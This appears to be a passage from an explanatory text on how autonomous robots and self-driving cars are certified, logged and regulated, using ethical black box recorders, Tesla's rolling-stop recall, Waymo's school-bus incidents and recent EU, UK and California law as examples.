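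IEEE 7001, which the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021, covers only transparency, but IEEE (2021) describes its levels as measurable and testable. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain that the draft distinguished users, bystanders and the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. The published version sets five levels for each of these five groups, from minimally acceptable to stringent. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the scales are separate because a user needs a simple account of what the system is doing, while an investigator has to trace the internal processes that led to an accident. A robot could therefore score well for investigators and badly for the resident. A robot that filmed her all night against her wishes and kept perfect records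 of it could also count as highly transparent.

Robots that have to balance pose a problem that older safety rules did not have to address. If someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, the arm can lose power and stay where it is. A humanoid that loses power falls over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. The International Organization for Standardization is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial balancing robots, with publication targeted for 2028. Makers cannot yet use it as evidence, and it will cover workplaces, not homes. ISO 13482, published in 2014, applies to personal care robots. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues point out that it covers safety hazards, including wrong decisions by the robot, but no ethical hazards.

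None of these standards contains the care robot's three promises. The company can use them to work out how to assess risks or what records to keep, but it still has to write its own specification of "off" and "beyond the prescription".

### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an *ethical black box*, a recorder like the one in an aircraft. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offers a draft standard for one. One record identifies the robot and gives contact details for a responsible person, another gives the number and dates of the stored entries, and the rest contain timestamped operational data. The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, a camera picture every ten seconds, and spoken or typed commands whenever they occur. Data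 flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

For the night the clocks go back in Britain, a good recorder might contain these invented entries, with its own clock set to Greenwich time:

| Recorder's clock | Robot's clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 00:30:00 | 01:30:00 | Decision: release tablet. Reason: dose due at 01:30 |
| 00:30:02 | 01:30:02 | Dispenser motor turns |
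| 01:30:00 | 01:30:00 | Decision: release tablet. Reason: dose due at 01:30 |
| 01:30:02 | 01:30:02 | Dispenser motor turns |

An investigator could see from this that the robot released two tablets an hour apart, that both were for the same scheduled dose, and that the robot's clock had repeated an hour. If the recorder had stored only the motor's movements, she would know about the second tablet but have to guess why the robot released it. The draft makes recording the robot's decisions and the reasons for them optional, so a company could follow it and record neither. Charisi and colleagues want a recorder to store the internal states of the robot's governor as well. With those, the investigator could tell whether the governor had checked and allowed the second dose or had never received the command.

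The draft is also weak when the company itself is under suspicion, because it protects each entry with only a non-cryptographic checksum. This can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits an entry can compute a new checksum to match. Digital signatures would be safer.

The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues give typical capacities of 17 to 25 hours for aircraft and as little as 30 seconds for some cars. If a daughter counts the tablets on Sunday, the record of Thursday may already be gone. A recorder that saves a picture every ten seconds would also break the promise about the camera if it continued after the resident had asked for the camera to be off. While the camera is off, the recorder should save only the fact that the camera has no power.

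Winfield, Winkle and colleagues work through a fictional accident very similar to the situation covered by the care robot's first promise. Rose, who lives alone with a robot, climbs on a chair, falls and lies on the kitchen floor until a neighbour finds her. The robot has not called anyone. Its recorder has no record of the fall. It shows a connection to the home's central hub that kept failing, strange sensor readings, and several spoken requests for help with the connection. The cleaner says she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week.

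The investigators use *why-because analysis*, checking for each suspected cause whether the outcome would still have happened without it. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, but that every route to an alarm had failed. The robot was too far away to hear Rose, and disinfectant had damaged its sensors. The broken connection cut the robot off from the sensors around the home. Rose was not wearing her alarm bracelet, which would not have worked anyway because its signal went through the same hub. The investigators recommend adding a backup mobile connection and having the robot report such faults to an engineer instead of to Rose.

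The story's writers planted the clues, so it illustrates the method without testing it. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) set a harder task in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out two accidents around a real exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. In the first, the wearer scuffled with a colleague, who fell. In the second, the wearer collapsed under a box after the exoskeleton lost power. Two investigators who had not been told the plot then questioned everyone and read the log.

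The investigators were confident that power had been lost, because every reading dropped to zero. They could not decide whether the wearer had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault that day had stopped it from recording the muscle sensors. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", yet it also recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry because a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. The zeros do seem ambiguous. Similarly, a log without a fall may mean that nobody fell or that the detector could not register a fall, as in Rose's case. The investigators warned that data logs are persuasive but incomplete.

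Aviation keeps this kind of investigation separate from the search for someone to blame, so that people will speak openly about their mistakes. This works well for preventing accidents, but it is less helpful to a family that needs the log the investigators use to claim compensation.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Regulators have had more practice with cars than with care robots. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve each model before sale. If a safety defect appears later, the maker has to recall the vehicles, which may now mean updating their software.

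In October 2020 Tesla gave some drivers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software with a feature called "rolling stop". It let the car pass through a junction where every road has a stop sign without stopping. As Tesla reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car would do this only if:

1. the driver had enabled the feature in the settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop;
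3. it was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h);
4. it detected no relevant moving cars nearby;
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists;
6. visibility was sufficient;
7. every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

This is a clear and fairly cautious rule. An engineer could formalise most of it, as researchers have done with the Highway Code, and might even prove that the car never rolled through unless all seven conditions held. The car would still have broken the law in most states, as Green Car Reports noted, because a stop sign has no exception for quiet junctions. The program did what its designers wanted, but they had given it an exception that no legislature had made. This was a failure of validation, so better verification would not have helped.

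NHTSA discussed the feature with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars, and it planned to disable the feature over the air from early February. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The feature had been in use for about 15 months and was not hidden from drivers, who had to switch it on.

Full Self-Driving was a driver-assistance system despite its name, so the person at the wheel was still legally the driver. A police officer who saw the car roll through a stop sign would have ticketed her for something Tesla's engineers had decided. She had chosen the setting, but she may well have assumed that a company would not offer an illegal one.

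Another recall followed the removal of the exception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* records that in January 2023 the agency raised concerns about the software in four kinds of road situation and asked for the recall, which covered 362,758 vehicles. Fortune (2023) lists not coming to a complete stop among the examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions.

### Waymo and the school buses

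Waymo does not seem to have intended its cars to pass stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus, and stay stopped, while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned about this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before.

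Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was meant to keep a car stopped for a school bus with its signals on, and also to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, which include buses. These aims had not conflicted until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

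An update to a different part of the program made two sensible rules clash, much as ALMI's rules about smoke and falls had clashed. The fix changed the order of priority, so waiting for the bus now outranks getting out of its way. The company had the right rule but the program didn't follow it, so this was a failure of verification. Running the same school-bus tests on every release might have caught the problem, if the simulated buses had behaved in a way that triggered the new predictions.

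Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event that Waymo knew of, every affected car had it. A week later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. She asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school times, as the district had requested, whether it had a correction, and whether it would file a recall.

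Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then there was nothing left to repair, so the recall mainly put the defect and its cause on the public record. Waymo reported that it had linked 12 police citations and no collisions to the fault. The district's number was higher partly because it included incidents filmed by its bus cameras, whether or not anyone issued a citation.

The incidents continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January 2026 and that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. If any of the nine happened before the August release, the cause given in the recall can't explain those.

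At least one later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

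A proof that the car never passes a bus it believes is loading children would still have held in this incident, because a person had supplied the false belief. How Waymo's cars behave around buses depends on its staff as well as its program, just as 1X's promises about remote operators do. An inspector should therefore ask how much a single answer from an assistant can override. A more cautious design would keep the car waiting while its cameras detected an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replied.

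Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall, but what human drivers do does not change whether this car broke the rule.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, it acted because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the date of the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that 2,895 vehicles are under review and quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, though the period includes the summer holidays. Neither agency has published a finding on what caused most of the later incidents.

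### What the law attaches to a breach

Neither recall depended on anything the companies had promised. NHTSA can act against an unsafe vehicle, and it would have had the same powers if Waymo had said nothing about school buses. Other laws deal more directly with a company's statements.

The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive American consumers, whatever they sell. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies more specifically to developers of the largest AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

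This law comes close to making a promised code enforceable, because the company writes the rules and the state can punish it for breaking them or misreporting its record. But the law is about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it doesn't cover a robot that secretly films one resident.

In the European Union, the buyer's best tool is probably ordinary consumer law. Courts consider the maker's public statements, including advertisements, when deciding whether goods are what the buyer could reasonably expect. If the camera does not turn off as advertised, the buyer doesn't have to show that the robot hurt anyone. She can demand a repair or replacement from the seller and, if that fails, her money back.

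The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and the injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume the defect if the company refuses to hand over evidence it has been ordered to disclose, so a missing black-box log could count against the company. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It would help a resident who had been given an overdose by a robot, but probably not one who had only been filmed.

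The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers robot safety, is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It will require an independent body to assess machine learning that performs a safety function and continues to evolve. For some autonomous machines, it will also require records of safety-related decisions to be kept for a year and records of installed safety software versions for five years, which will make part of the ethical black box compulsory. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine will take on the manufacturer's duties for that modification. This may include the technician whom the son paid to disable the camera command.

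The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, automatic logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A company that sells a robot in December 2026 does not have to meet them yet.

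Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility most clearly. Each vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for what the car does while it drives itself. If Tesla's cars had been authorised under such a law, the rolling stops would have been Tesla's offence, not the driver's. Giving the regulator false safety information can also be a crime. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

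The Act requires ministers to set safety principles under which these vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, and the five people who passed the bus in Austin would not meet it. The risk that a vehicle will break a traffic law has to be acceptably low, but it does not have to be zero, so a company that promised its vehicles would never break one would be promising more than the law requires. Somebody will have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

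### Whether certification can keep up with updates

One view is that certifying a machine whose program keeps changing is close to pointless. An inspector who approved Waymo's software in July 2025 might have been right that it handled school buses correctly, but her certificate would have been worthless by the middle of September. Requiring a new certificate for every release would also slow corrections. Waymo began to install its first correction six days after deciding to release it. If a regulator had needed three months to approve it, cars with the known fault would have stayed on the road until February unless Waymo had withdrawn them. On this view, regulators should watch machines in use and act quickly when something goes wrong.

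The drawback is that somebody has to be in danger before the regulator learns anything. Children were getting off the bus in Atlanta when the car drove around it. Englert and colleagues' demand that makers prove their programs correct before selling them therefore looks more attractive, at least for parts small enough to prove.

Others think certification can adapt by covering how the maker produces updates as well as each version. A United Nations regulation on car software, which the EU applies, already works this way. An authority audits how a carmaker manages its updates, and the carmaker then has to check whether each update affects anything the authority approved. Similarly, the Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment only for changes that the maker did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk.

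The weak point is deciding which changes matter. Waymo's August release altered predictions about other road users, and the company could easily have classified it as an improvement with no bearing on school buses. A maker that sorts updates by their intended effect will miss this kind of fault. It would be safer to run a fixed set of tests for every promise in the code on every release, however unrelated the update seems.

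Learned components sharpen the disagreement because retraining can change any part of a robot's behaviour. A certificate for the care robot's fall detector could state the detection rate one version achieved in tests, set an expiry date, and require reports of falls the detector misses in people's homes. The certificate would lapse if the detection rate in homes were much worse than in the tests.

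The time an inspector may take should depend on the fault. The care robot's double dose happens only when the clocks go back, so the regulator has most of a year to examine the correction before it is needed. But if the detector misses people who fall in dark bedrooms, the company should warn every family the same day, and the regulator should not take a year to examine the new version.
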